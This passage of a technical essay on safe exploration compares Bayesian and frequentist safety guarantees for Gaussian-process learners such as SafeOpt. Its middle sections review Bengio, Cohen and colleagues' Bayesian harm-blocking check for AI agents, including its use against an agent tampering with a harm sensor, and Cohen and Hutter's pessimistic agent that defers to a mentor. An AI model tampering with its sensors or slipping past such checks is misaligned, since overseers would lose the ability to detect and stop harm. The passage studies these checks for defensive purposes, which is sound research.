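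Every function on a finite grid has a finite norm, but the conflict remains. The squared norm of a draw on n points follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, so its mean is n. On the row of eight settings from the SafeOpt example, about 14 per cent of draws have a norm of at most 2. On the drone's 10,000 combinations, a typical draw has a norm of about 100. An engineer who believes the GP prior and sets B = 2 there is assuming a bound that the prior makes almost impossible.

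The band around μ can still have a high posterior probability, because it restricts only the function's values. The variance of f(x) is the sum of λ_i φ_i(x)², in which later components count less and less, while the norm counts every component equally. For example, with the least smooth version of a kernel that Kanagawa and colleagues give for periodic functions, the 21 components up to frequency 10 account for 96 per cent of the variance at every point. The infinitely many remaining components account for only 4 per cent, but they make the norm infinite.

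A draw therefore looks like a fairly smooth function with faint, fine-grained roughness. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) notes that the posterior mean lies in the RKHS even though the draws do not. The difference between a draw and the mean therefore also has an infinite norm, which puts every draw outside the ellipsoid that the frequentist proofs construct. But the roughness hardly changes the function's values, so a draw can easily stay within βσ(x) of the mean at all x. The band can have a posterior probability of 95 per cent even though the ellipsoid inside it has probability zero.

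The frequentist theorem therefore covers only functions to which the prior assigns probability zero, so the theorem for random draws would remain true even if its band missed every one of them. Kanagawa and colleagues see no contradiction between the two approaches, since RKHS functions can approximate the draws well and the estimates from both approaches converge at the same optimal rate under matching conditions. This is reassuring about the posterior mean, but a safe learner also needs the band to have the right width, which a convergence rate does not establish.

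### How often Bayesian sets contain a fixed truth

A *credible set* is a set with a stated posterior probability. Its frequentist coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the truth, when the true function stays fixed and the noise is new each time.

With a fixed, finite number of unknowns, a credible set's posterior probability and its coverage usually agree once there are enough data. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under mild conditions, the posterior approaches a Gaussian distribution around an efficient estimate, and credible sets become confidence sets. Suppose there is one unknown value, with a standard Gaussian prior and a noise standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −3. After one reading, the 95 per cent credible interval contains the true value in only 41 per cent of repetitions. In nearly all the misses, the whole interval lies above the true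 value, which is the dangerous direction for a safety function. After 100 readings, the coverage is 94 per cent because the data outweigh the prior.

With an unknown function, this recovery can fail. More readings determine the function's broad shape, but they also begin to reveal finer details, where the prior still has a strong influence. Dennis Cox showed in 1993 that, in regression with a Gaussian prior, the coverage of several kinds of credible set falls arbitrarily close to zero at infinitely many sample sizes for almost every function drawn from the prior. At any one sample size, coverage averaged over the prior is still correct, but the functions that the set misses change as data accumulate.

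In 1999, David Freedman studied the squared distance between the true function and the posterior mean. He found that the variance of this distance under the posterior scales differently from its variance over repeated noise, as *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2014) recounts. The prior pulls the estimate towards the prior mean, which produces a fixed bias when the function is fixed, but the bias is random under the posterior. *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) calls the early results "discouraging" because coverage can tend to zero even with Gaussian priors in the white noise model, a standard idealization of regression.

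Freedman's result concerns distance measured over the whole function, so it does not give the error rate of a safety test at a single x. But it does show that a posterior probability is not necessarily a coverage probability.

Later work found ways to recover coverage. *Nonparametric Bernstein–von Mises theorems in Gaussian white noise* (Castillo and Nickl, 2012) constructs credible sets whose coverage approaches exactly 1 − α and whose size shrinks at nearly the best possible rate. One technique in this literature is to measure distance so that fine detail counts less. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) derives confidence sets from credible sets and argues that this refutes Freedman's pessimistic conclusion.

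Most of these results concern the limit of infinite data. *On frequentist coverage errors of Bayesian credible sets in moderately high dimensions* (2018) notes that few results show how large a credible band's coverage error is. That error is what matters for safe exploration. The drone team made 30 flights and relied on the band from the first flight away from the seed.

### The case for a cutoff

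A Bayesian can reply that a norm bound is also prior knowledge, and that its sharp cutoff is awkward. With B = 2, the safety guarantee covers a function with norm 1.99 but not one with norm 2.01. B is also hard to set in practice, and it may be easier to say how much similar machines vary, especially with data from some of them. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) builds such data into the prior by modelling the old and new systems together.

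The two teams disagree about how far to trust the result. Li, Duennbier and colleagues call GPs the gold standard for calibrated uncertainty, while Zhang and colleagues stress that the GP model is generally wrong in some respect, so its intervals have no guaranteed coverage. Zhang's objection seems stronger here, because a GP can be better calibrated than other models and still be badly wrong about the particular machine being tested.

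The better argument for a cutoff is that it can weigh risk against benefit. If a safe trial is worth G and an unsafe one costs C, and p is the probability that the trial is unsafe, running it pays on average when

(1 − p) · G > p · C, that is, when p < G / (G + C)

If a crash does 99 times as much harm as a successful trial does good, the right α is 1 per cent. If a violation only interrupts the test and does as much harm as a successful trial does good, the right α is 50 per cent. *Safe Active Learning for Gaussian Differential Equations* (2024) similarly recommends requiring a lower probability of safety where a violation only causes a delay and a higher one where it could seriously damage the system. *SafeAPT* (2022), a method for transferring robot skills from simulation to hardware, uses its multiplier to balance safety against reward. Its bound on violations also depends on an accurate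 GP.

A confidence set cannot support this calculation because it only separates the functions that remain possible from those that don't, and gives no probability to multiply by a loss. The unanimity rule therefore treats a possible broken rotor the same as a possible slightly late delivery.

A cutoff sets a hard limit on the risk of each trial. Some constrained optimizers instead multiply a trial's expected benefit by its probability of being safe. As Li, Duennbier and colleagues point out, these methods do not exclude unsafe trials. They can choose a trial with a 50 per cent chance of failure if its expected benefit is large enough, so they are mostly useful for problems where a violation does no serious harm.

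The calculation becomes less convincing as the stakes rise, because a more severe failure calls for a smaller α, and a very small α depends on the far tail of the posterior. With α = 0.0002, the fuel injection model would have to be right about events that happen once in 5,000 ramps, after starting from 25 ramps. A few dozen readings can show whether the model's typical errors are about the right size, but they can hardly test what it predicts about errors this rare, so at that α the cutoff depends almost entirely on the prior's Gaussian shape and its kernel.

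## Confidence sets built from a posterior, and one example judged by all three rules

A learner that computes a posterior can still have a guarantee that holds for a fixed true hypothesis. A cutoff depends on how much probability the unsafe hypotheses still have, whereas a confidence set can depend on how far the data have lowered each hypothesis's probability from its prior probability.

Suppose the learner has a finite or countable list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every possible reading. Hypothesis i has prior probability w_i and, after t readings, posterior probability w_i(t). The *ratio set* is

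F_t = { i : w_i(t) / w_i > δ }

With δ = 0.05, a hypothesis stays in the set until its posterior probability falls to 5 per cent of its prior probability. A hypothesis with a prior of 0.6 leaves when its posterior reaches 0.03, and one with a prior of one in a million leaves at one in 20 million.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ratio set contains the true hypothesis at all times. They developed the result for sampling from a finite population, such as voters in a poll, but it applies wherever a learner can compute a posterior.

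### Why the truth stays in the set

By Bayes' rule, the true hypothesis's prior divided by its posterior is

R_t = Σ_j w_j p_j(data) / p*(data)

Here p_j(data) is the probability of the readings so far under hypothesis j, and p*(data) is their probability under the true hypothesis. Before any data arrive, R equals 1.

A new reading y multiplies R by m(y)/p*(y), where p*(y) is the true probability of y given the past and m(y) is the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posteriors. Since y occurs with probability p*(y), the expected value of this factor is

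Σ_y p*(y) · m(y)/p*(y) = Σ_y m(y) ≤ 1

So R never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale, like the gambler's fortune in the proof of Abbasi-Yadkori's bound. The calculation holds for any trial the learner picks, so the learner can use past readings to choose its next trial.

*Ville's inequality* states that a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. To prove it, we stop the process as soon as it reaches 1/δ, or after n steps if it has not. Stopping cannot raise the expected value above 1. If P is the probability of reaching 1/δ within n steps, the expected value at the stop is at least P/δ, so P ≤ δ. This bound holds for every n, so it also holds for an unlimited run.

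The true hypothesis leaves the ratio set exactly when R reaches 1/δ, so this happens in at most a fraction δ of runs. This bound holds however small the true hypothesis's prior is, as long as it is above zero.

### Three hypotheses about the next speed

An engineer has run a machine at one speed and wants to know whether the next speed is safe. The engineer considers three hypotheses, and the measurement noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1.

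| Hypothesis | Predicted reading at the tested speed | Next speed | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | safe | 0.60 |
| B | 2 | safe | 0.39 |
| C | 1 | unsafe | 0.01 |

The engineer takes four readings at the tested speed: 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8. Their mean is 2.2. After n readings with mean ȳ, the posterior of each hypothesis is proportional to its prior times exp(−n(ȳ − prediction)²/2). The products are 0.167 for A, 0.360 for B and 0.00056 for C. Dividing each product by their sum gives posteriors of 0.316, 0.683 and 0.001.

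The next table shows the result of each rule as the readings arrive, and then after four more readings that leave the mean at 2.2. The last column assumes that the engineer knows the noise never exceeds 1.5, instead of assuming Gaussian noise.

| Readings | Posterior of C | Posterior ÷ prior | 95 per cent cutoff | Ratio set, δ = 0.05 | Version space, Gaussian noise | Version space, noise at most 1.5 |
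|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1.00 | allow | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 1 | 0.014 | 1.41 | allow | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 2 | 0.010 | 1.01 | allow | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.42 | allow | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.106 | allow | refuse | refuse | allow |
| 8 | 0.00008 | 0.008 | allow | allow | refuse | allow |

The cutoff allows the next speed before the engineer has measured anything, because C has a prior probability of only 1 per cent. On a machine where C is true, a learner with this cutoff can choose the unsafe speed first in every session.

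The ratio set does not allow the next speed after four readings because C's probability has fallen by only 89 per cent from its prior value. Six readings with the same mean would remove C. If C is true, the ratio set wrongly allows the next speed after four readings in about 0.4 per cent of repetitions, compared with 26 per cent for the cutoff applied at that point. The ratio set's error rate is well below 5 per cent here because its guarantee also has to cover every later moment.

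If the engineer assumes Gaussian noise, the version space never drops C. If the engineer assumes the noise never exceeds 1.5, the reading of 2.8 rules out C, because C would need an error of 1.8. A and B remain, and the next speed is safe under both. But if the noise is actually Gaussian, a version space that assumes the 1.5 limit has a 44 per cent chance of discarding C within four readings when C is true.

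### Unanimity limits the posterior risk, but not the other way round

If every hypothesis in the ratio set makes a trial safe, all the unsafe hypotheses are outside the set. Each of them has a posterior of at most δ times its prior, so

P(unsafe | data) = Σ w_i(t) ≤ δ · Σ w_i ≤ δ

where the sums run over the unsafe hypotheses. Any trial that the ratio set allows at δ = 0.05 therefore also passes a 95 per cent cutoff. The middle term gives a stronger limit when the unsafe hypotheses started with little probability. In the example, it is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005.

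The converse is false. At the fourth reading, the posterior probability of harm is 0.1 per cent, far below the 5 per cent limit, but C is still in the ratio set. A small posterior can come from strong evidence or from a small prior, and only strong evidence removes a hypothesis from the ratio set.

The ratio set is never empty, because the priors and the posteriors both sum to 1, so the posteriors cannot all be below the priors. A version space can become empty when every hypothesis on the list is wrong, which lets the learner detect the problem. The ratio set still contains at least one of the wrong hypotheses in that case, and the learner may rely on it.

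### What a bad prior costs

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas stress that their sets are not credible sets, even though they use a prior and a posterior. The coverage guarantee holds for any prior that gives every possibility some weight. A better prior gives a smaller set. In one example, an urn contains 650 green balls and 350 red ones. After 61 draws, the 95 per cent sets no longer overlap, and an observer can conclude that there are more green balls than red.

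The same method repairs the earlier example of a true value of −3 under a standard Gaussian prior, with a noise standard deviation of 1, where the 95 per cent credible interval usually missed the truth after one reading. With probability densities in place of probabilities, the ratio set contains every value θ with

(θ − ȳ)² < [ 2 ln(1/δ) + ln(n + 1) + nȳ²/(n + 1) ] / n

If the first reading is −3, the credible interval runs from −2.9 to −0.1 and misses the true value, while the ratio set runs from −6.3 to 0.3. After 100 readings that average −3, the ratio set extends 0.44 on each side of that average, and the credible interval extends 0.20 on each side of its centre. The ratio set widens as the readings move away from the prior mean of zero, because its last term grows.

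*Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) applies martingale methods to Bayesian optimization and gives a guarantee that holds even if the GP prior is wrong. If the prior is right, the ordinary posterior gives tighter sets. The martingale band is very wide at first and narrows as data accumulate. Its early width is a particular problem for a safe learner, which may be unable to certify even its first step beyond the seed set.

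### Hypotheses that the data cannot separate

The engineer could eliminate C because it predicted a different reading at the tested speed. Suppose a new hypothesis D takes 0.01 of B's prior, leaving B with 0.38. D also predicts a reading of 2 at the tested speed, but under D the next speed is unsafe. Every reading multiplies the probabilities of B and D by the same factor, so D's ratio always equals B's. If the true value is 2, that ratio approaches 2.6 as readings accumulate, and the ratio set never allows the next speed. D's posterior approaches 2.6 per cent, so a 95 per cent cutoff eventually allows the next speed, but a 99 per cent cutoff does not.

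A norm bound or a Lipschitz constant excludes such twins if they differ too sharply between nearby trials, but a very broad class, such as all computer programs, includes them. For every program that fits the data, another makes the same predictions so far but predicts disaster after the next action. Both have the same ratio, so a learner can never act if it requires every hypothesis in the ratio set to agree that an action is safe. To permit any action, it has to ignore some hypotheses because their priors are small, even though no reading counts against them.

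### The committee argument

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) presents such a method. The team wants a check that blocks an AI system's dangerous actions while the system is running. They begin with the case where several theories fit the data equally well and one is correct, but nobody knows which. A vote among the theories can overrule the correct one when it predicts harm, but the highest estimate of harm can never be below the correct theory's estimate. In practice, theories are not equally plausible, so the team uses their posteriors to decide which ones to include.

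Their first result covers independent observations from one fixed distribution. If the list of theories is countable, all of them are distinct and the true one has a positive prior, its posterior approaches 1. After some finite number of observations it therefore has the highest posterior and keeps it. From then on, the learner can take the theory τ that maximizes

posterior(τ) × harm(τ)

where harm(τ) is the probability of harm that τ predicts for the action. This value is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof compares τ with the true theory τ*:

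posterior(τ*) · harm(τ) ≥ posterior(τ) · harm(τ) ≥ posterior(τ*) · harm(τ*)

The first step holds because τ* has the highest posterior, and the second because τ maximizes the product. Dividing by posterior(τ*) gives the result.

For example, suppose A and B each predict a 1 per cent chance of harm at the next speed, while C predicts certain harm. After one reading, C has the largest product, 0.014, so the estimate of harm is 100 per cent. After four readings, B's product of 0.0068 exceeds C's 0.0011, and the estimate falls to 1 per cent. But the theorem does not give the number of observations needed for a reliable estimate, so a learner cannot use the theorem to certify its first risky action.

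An agent that chooses its actions based on past results does not produce independent data. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use Ville's inequality to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth never falls below δ times its prior. The same fact justifies the ratio set. It also implies an upper limit on the true probability of harm, which is the largest product of a hypothesis's posterior and its predicted probability of harm, divided by δ · w*, where w* is the truth's prior. This limit can exceed 1, which makes it useless. In the original example, where A and B predict no harm, setting w* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 gives a limit of 2.1 after four readings and 0.17 after eight.

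Their stronger result uses a set of plausible theories. The learner ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least η times the sum of its own posterior and those of all theories ranked above it. If η is below δ · w*, the set contains the truth throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the highest harm estimate in the set is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every step.

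This set is always finite, even if the list of hypotheses is infinite, but the same η has to work for every hypothesis. To protect against C at δ = 0.05, η must be below 0.0005. Then C is still in the set after four readings and is removed by the eighth, as in the ratio set. But an η low enough to protect a rare hypothesis also makes the learner slower to rule out common ones. A would remain in this set until its posterior fell to about 0.0005, whereas the ratio set would drop it at 0.03.

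A small η can also protect against tampering. Suppose the learner receives a report whenever harm occurs under one theory, but only when a sensor records harm under another. The two theories predict the same reports while the sensor works, so the set is likely to contain both during that time if η is small enough. If interference with the sensor counts as harm under the first theory, the check can then block the first attempt to tamper.

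### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these checks in a simulated game with ten possible actions. In each episode, the program gives every action a random list of ten bits and draws a hidden list of the same length. An action's average reward is the number of positions where its list and the hidden list both have a 1, and each reward includes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent receives the actions' lists and initially assigns equal probability to all 1,024 possible hidden lists.

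If a reward exceeds a certain threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward that the best action offers, so the agent's preference for high rewards pushes it towards danger. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the team ran 10,000 episodes. They compared four ways of estimating harm:

- the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm
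- the highest estimate in the set of plausible theories
- the average estimate, weighted by the posterior
- the estimate from the true hidden list, which a real agent would not have

The agent could not take an action if its estimated probability of harm exceeded a chosen limit. If no action passed, the episode ended.

With a limit of 0.1, even the check based on the true list allowed many explosions. If every action carried a 10 per cent risk, 93 per cent of full-length episodes would end in an explosion. Dividing a total risk of 5 per cent equally over the 25 steps would give a limit of 0.002 per action.

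The results for the set of plausible theories depended heavily on η. When η was close to 0, the check rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little reward and rarely died. When η was close to 1, the check rejected few actions, and the agent died often. At intermediate values, the check performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward and sometimes the reverse. These results therefore give no clear reason to prefer the check to simple averaging at those values.

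Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a guarantee at δ = 0.05 requires η below 0.00005. If η is above about 0.001, the theorem gives no guarantee. The team also measured how often the highest estimate in the set was above the true risk when the agent chose actions at random. This happened more often than the theorem requires, but with large η the check usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion. Less dangerous actions, where an overestimate matters less, raised the overall rate.

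### When the truth is not on the list

All these guarantees require the truth to have a positive prior. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a learner that considers only two theories, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. If the probability of heads is 0.7 under the first theory and 0.3 under the second, four more heads than tails gives the first theory a posterior of 97 per cent, and four more tails than heads gives it 3 per cent. The posterior never settles, because over an unlimited run each theory comes arbitrarily close to certainty infinitely often.

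If the true theory is missing from the learner's set and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories that best predict the data. Those theories can still be wrong about harm. If D were true but the engineer had never thought of it, many readings near 2 would concentrate the posterior on B, and the ratio set would allow the unsafe speed.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

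Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent that assumes the worst among its most probable models of the world. The agent adds models to a set in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their total exceeds a chosen level q. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward under any model in the set and picks the plan for which this is highest.

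In the engineer's example, the set with q = 0.95 excludes C before the first reading, because A and B already hold 99 per cent of the probability. With q = 0.999, C is in the set after four readings and out after eight. Choosing the set by posterior mass can therefore exclude a dangerous hypothesis from the start because its prior is low, which is also a weakness of the cutoff.

The agent's safety theorem relies on twins. For any event E, such as a particular kind of accident, let the twin be a model that matches the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as the twin is in the set, any plan that causes E has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks its mentor for help. If w_E is the twin's prior, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

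(1 − q) / w_E

The designers do not need to describe E or even think of it. The class of models only has to contain the twin. But if w_E is one in a million, keeping the failure probability below 5 per cent requires 1 − q to be below 0.00000005.

Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone at first, so that the true model would already have a high posterior when the agent took over. The twin's posterior would rise in the same proportion, because the two models fit the data equally well until E occurs. If the twin started with a thousandth of the true model's prior, it would still have a thousandth of the true model's posterior.

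The mentor also keeps pessimism from making the agent useless. At each step, the agent draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates the reward the mentor would expect. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case reward is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring approaches zero.

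The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time because heads gives twice the reward of tails. However, the agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as the mentor only asymptotically, and it is practical to compute only with very simple model classes. Cohen and Hutter also cite a 2003 experimental study in which extreme pessimism, planning for the worst possible return, did more harm than good.

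### Asking when hypotheses disagree

How cautious a learner should be depends on how much it loses by refusing a trial. If the engineer has only three hypotheses and can test the current speed cheaply, the ratio set is the better choice, since a few more readings remove C. If each reading is expensive and the prior is based on many similar machines, waiting is harder to justify. After four readings, running the next speed has a positive expected value unless the loss from an unsafe trial is more than about 940 times the gain from a safe one. With a class as rich as all programs, the ratio set cannot be used, and the prior has to determine which dangers the learner ignores.

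If the learner can ask a person, it can do so instead of refusing to act. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that does this while copying a demonstrator. It selects plausible models of the demonstrator by the same rule with η that Bengio and colleagues later used. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives, and it takes the action with that probability. It asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose there are two actions and three models, which give the first action probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The lowest probabilities are 0.5 for the first action and 0.2 for the second, so the learner asks the demonstrator with probability 0.3.

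Cohen and colleagues tested this on a simulated travel agency with three demanding clients and 531,441 possible models of the employee who recommends restaurants. They set η to 10⁻¹⁴, and the possible models included the true one. A client left if the recommendations clearly did not match the client's tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client left, and the learner asked roughly 487 questions per run. A client needed a recommendation in three eighths of the steps on average, so the learner asked a question in about 4 per cent of those steps.

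The number of questions can be much larger if the hypotheses disagree one at a time. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Michael Cohen's 2021 post about this work, Paul Christiano described a case with N hypotheses and N decisions. All the wrong hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action on one decision, and on each of the others only one wrong hypothesis objects to the correct action. The learner cannot tell these cases apart, so it has to ask every time. With equal priors, the number of questions is one divided by the prior of the truth, much like the worst case for KWIK learning. Cohen considered this implausible in the real world because a typical observation would eliminate many hypotheses at once.

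Vanessa Kosoy proposed asking less often by assuming limits on the priors. For yes-or-no decisions and deterministic hypotheses, suppose the truth has a prior of at least p and all the deliberately misleading hypotheses have a combined prior of at most e. The learner discards hypotheses with priors below p. It acts without asking when one answer's surviving hypotheses outweigh the other's by more than e, or when the other answer has none left. Each question at first eliminates about half of the surviving prior weight, and later removes at least one hypothesis with a prior of at least p. The total number of questions is roughly log(1/e) + e/p, which for e = 0.01 and p = 0.001 is on the order of 17 instead of 1,000. Christiano accepted the calculation but saw a significant chance that e/p is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would be far too many questions for anyone to answer.

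## When the assumptions are wrong: fixed multipliers and unknown norms

A theorem about a learner's hypotheses protects nobody if the truth is not among them. For SafeOpt, the hypotheses are the functions that satisfy the norm bound, and its confidence sets are calibrated if five premises hold:

- f belongs to the RKHS of the kernel.
- The norm of f is at most B.
- The noise has mean zero and tails no heavier than the formula assumes.
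- The length scale and other kernel settings are right.
- The program uses the multiplier that the theorem gives.

Fiedler and colleagues used simulations to test what happens when some of these assumptions fail. In the simulations, they knew the true function and could count the unsafe runs.

### A fixed multiplier of 2

Programmers routinely break the last premise by using a fixed multiplier, and published SafeOpt-type programs have used 2, 3 and 4. To test the value 2, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions on [−2, 2], each with norm 10 under a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 0.14. For each function, they produced 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings and checked whether the band contained the whole function. On average, the function left the band in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

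The standard deviation across functions was 3,882. It would have been 4,453 if each function had left the band either always or never, so the failures were heavily concentrated in some of the functions. An engineer has only one function and does not know whether it is one of these.

The clustering may be because the readings all came from between 0 and 1, while the check covered the whole interval. Far from the readings, the band returns to the prior, which runs from −2 to 2 when β = 2. A function with norm 10 can reach 10, and if it exceeds 2 there, it leaves the band in every data set, whatever the noise.

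A function can leave the band without causing an unsafe trial, so the team also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function. They set the threshold slightly below the function's average value and gave the algorithm a correct Lipschitz constant. For the computed multipliers, they set δ to 1 per cent. Performance in the table is the final setting's margin above the threshold as a share of the highest possible margin.

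| Multiplier | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Computed with B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Computed with B = 10, the true norm | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Computed with B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

With the fixed multiplier, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function included an unsafe trial. This happened even with the correct Lipschitz constant, because SafeOpt extends its lower bounds from trial to trial, and if a bound is too high at one trial, SafeOpt can classify unsafe neighbours as safe. Using the valid multiplier with the true norm eliminated the unsafe runs but led to the failed starts described in the comparison with LoSBO.

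### A norm bound that is too small

In the second row of the table, the program used the theorem's formula with an assumed norm one quarter of the true value. On the worst function, 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe, compared with the theorem's limit of about 100.

The average failure rate over all 100 functions was 0.86 per cent, within the promised 1 per cent. An engineer who validated the procedure on simulated functions and looked only at the average would have approved it. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and the engineer's machine may behave like the function with a 13 per cent failure rate.

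### Why nobody can look up B

Unlike a Lipschitz constant, the RKHS norm has no direct physical meaning and depends on the kernel as well as the function. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) list exact norms for simple functions on the interval from −1 to 1. Under three Matérn kernels of increasing smoothness, sin(2πx) has norms of 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7. A smoother kernel does not always give a larger norm, since the norms for exp(−0.5x) are 1.74, 1.85 and 1.39.

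Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm. For many kernels, it is a weighted integral over the function's frequencies, with the most weight on high frequencies. An engineer may know roughly how much a drone's tracking error changes with its gains, but not how much of that change occurs at each frequency. Other formulas approach the norm through the function's exact values at finitely many points, but a computer can get only a lower bound from them. Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case in which anyone has derived a numerical upper bound from ordinary prior knowledge. In their 2025 summary for control engineers, they conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms that depend on this bound cannot currently ensure safety in practice.

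Readings from the system can only prove that B is too small. Among all functions that pass through a set of exact readings, one has the smallest norm, and the norm of the true function f is at least as large. If that smallest norm exceeds B, B is too small. If it doesn't, f may still be much rougher between the readings, so its norm may still exceed B.

Choosing a very large B to be safe can stop exploration, and without a way to estimate the norm, nobody can tell how large B needs to be. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the learner spends 20 trials measuring its seed. The posterior standard deviation there falls to 0.022. Since β is always larger than B, the lower bound is still more than 0.22 below the mean if B = 10, and more than 0.45 below it if B = 20. If the seed's value exceeds the threshold by less than this gap, the learner cannot certify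 even the nearest neighbour. In the simulations, doubling B from its true value raised the share of runs that never got started from 30 to 68 per cent.

### Why tuning the multiplier on the machine defeats its purpose

Machine learning engineers usually tune a parameter by trying several values. Testing a value of β means running the learner with it and seeing whether anything breaks. But SafeOpt is meant for systems that must be safe from the first trial, so tuning β this way exposes the machine to the failures that β should prevent.

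Safe runs are also weak evidence that a multiplier is safe. With β = 2, 71 per cent of runs on the worst function were safe, so five safe runs in a row would occur 19 per cent of the time. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that a multiplier's failure rate is below 1 per cent, an engineer would need 299 safe runs in a row. Running that many complete tuning sessions on a machine would defeat the purpose of an algorithm designed to save trials.

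Fiedler and colleagues accept that a fixed multiplier can be a useful heuristic. They describe choosing β from past experience as a form of cautious optimization, which may suit a robot that can survive an occasional fall.

### Wrong kernel settings

The norm bound also stops being valid if the kernel changes. The function exp(−x²/2) has norm 1 under a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 1. Its norm is 1.9 with a length scale of 1.4 and infinite with 1.5, so at 1.5 the function is no longer in the RKHS. With a Matérn kernel, a function stays in the RKHS when the length scale increases, but its norm can grow greatly. For one parameter and a Matérn kernel as smooth as the drone's, a length scale four times too long can multiply the norm by up to eight.

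Fiedler and colleagues tested this error using Matérn kernels. They gave SafeOpt the true norm, computed under the correct length scale, but made the model's length scale four times too long. They report unsafe trials in 12.57 per cent of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 per cent) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the average cannot exceed the maximum, but each is about ten times the promised rate. Making the length scale five times too short reduced performance more than making it too long.

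Using the wrong type of kernel barely changed the results. The team generated functions from a Matérn kernel and modelled them with a squared-exponential kernel of the same length scale, whose RKHS contains only much smoother functions. They suspect that the correct length scale mattered more than the type of kernel. In short runs like these, violating the assumption that the function belongs to the RKHS can be less dangerous than setting a numerical parameter incorrectly.

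Engineers may still want to check that the safety function belongs to the kernel's RKHS when they define it. Wenzel and colleagues include |x|, which has a kink at zero. Its norm is 1.53 under the roughest of their kernels and infinite under the two smoother ones. A robot's smallest distance to an obstacle can have such a kink, because the closest point can jump from one part of the path to another as the gains change. On a finite grid, the norm under the smoother kernels is finite, but it grows without limit as the grid gets finer.

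Many programs also re-estimate the length scale from the data during a run, but the safety theorems above assume a fixed kernel. Theory for adaptive settings is developing slowly. LoSBO avoids the problem entirely by basing safety on a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise. Other researchers have tried to keep the kernel-based bounds and replace the problematic assumption.

### Estimating the norm from random functions

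Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, replace the guessed B with an estimate that the learner recalculates in each round:

1. Generate 1,000 random functions that agree with the readings so far, apart from noise. Each is a weighted sum of about 500 kernel functions. The weights at past trials make the function fit the readings, and the program draws the other weights at random between −1 and 1.
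2. Calculate the norm of each random function and sort the norms.
3. Discard some of the largest norms, at most about 80, and use the largest remaining one as B. A neural network trained on simulated runs also estimates the norm, and B may not fall below its estimate.

The new assumption is that the true function's norm and the random functions' norms are independent draws from the same distribution. If so, the estimate is high enough with probability at least 90 per cent. There is a 1 per cent chance that an unlucky set of random functions makes this bound false. With a δ of 1 per cent for the noise, the guarantee is that a run is safe with probability at least 89 per cent.

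The assumption is hard to defend for a single machine, because its function is fixed and its designers do not know what distribution the function came from. Tokmak and colleagues concede that they are "essentially" in the Bayesian setting. For an earlier algorithm, PACSBO (2024), the same group assumed that the random functions' norms exceed the true norm on average. They gave a guarantee for the norm estimate but no proof that the resulting algorithm was safe.

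The team tested the estimate on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, and it was too low for only two of them. The test was rather favourable because the estimates started out above every true norm. Before any data arrive, the average squared norm of the random functions is about 500/3, which corresponds to a norm of about 13. A function with a norm of 50 would be a harder case.

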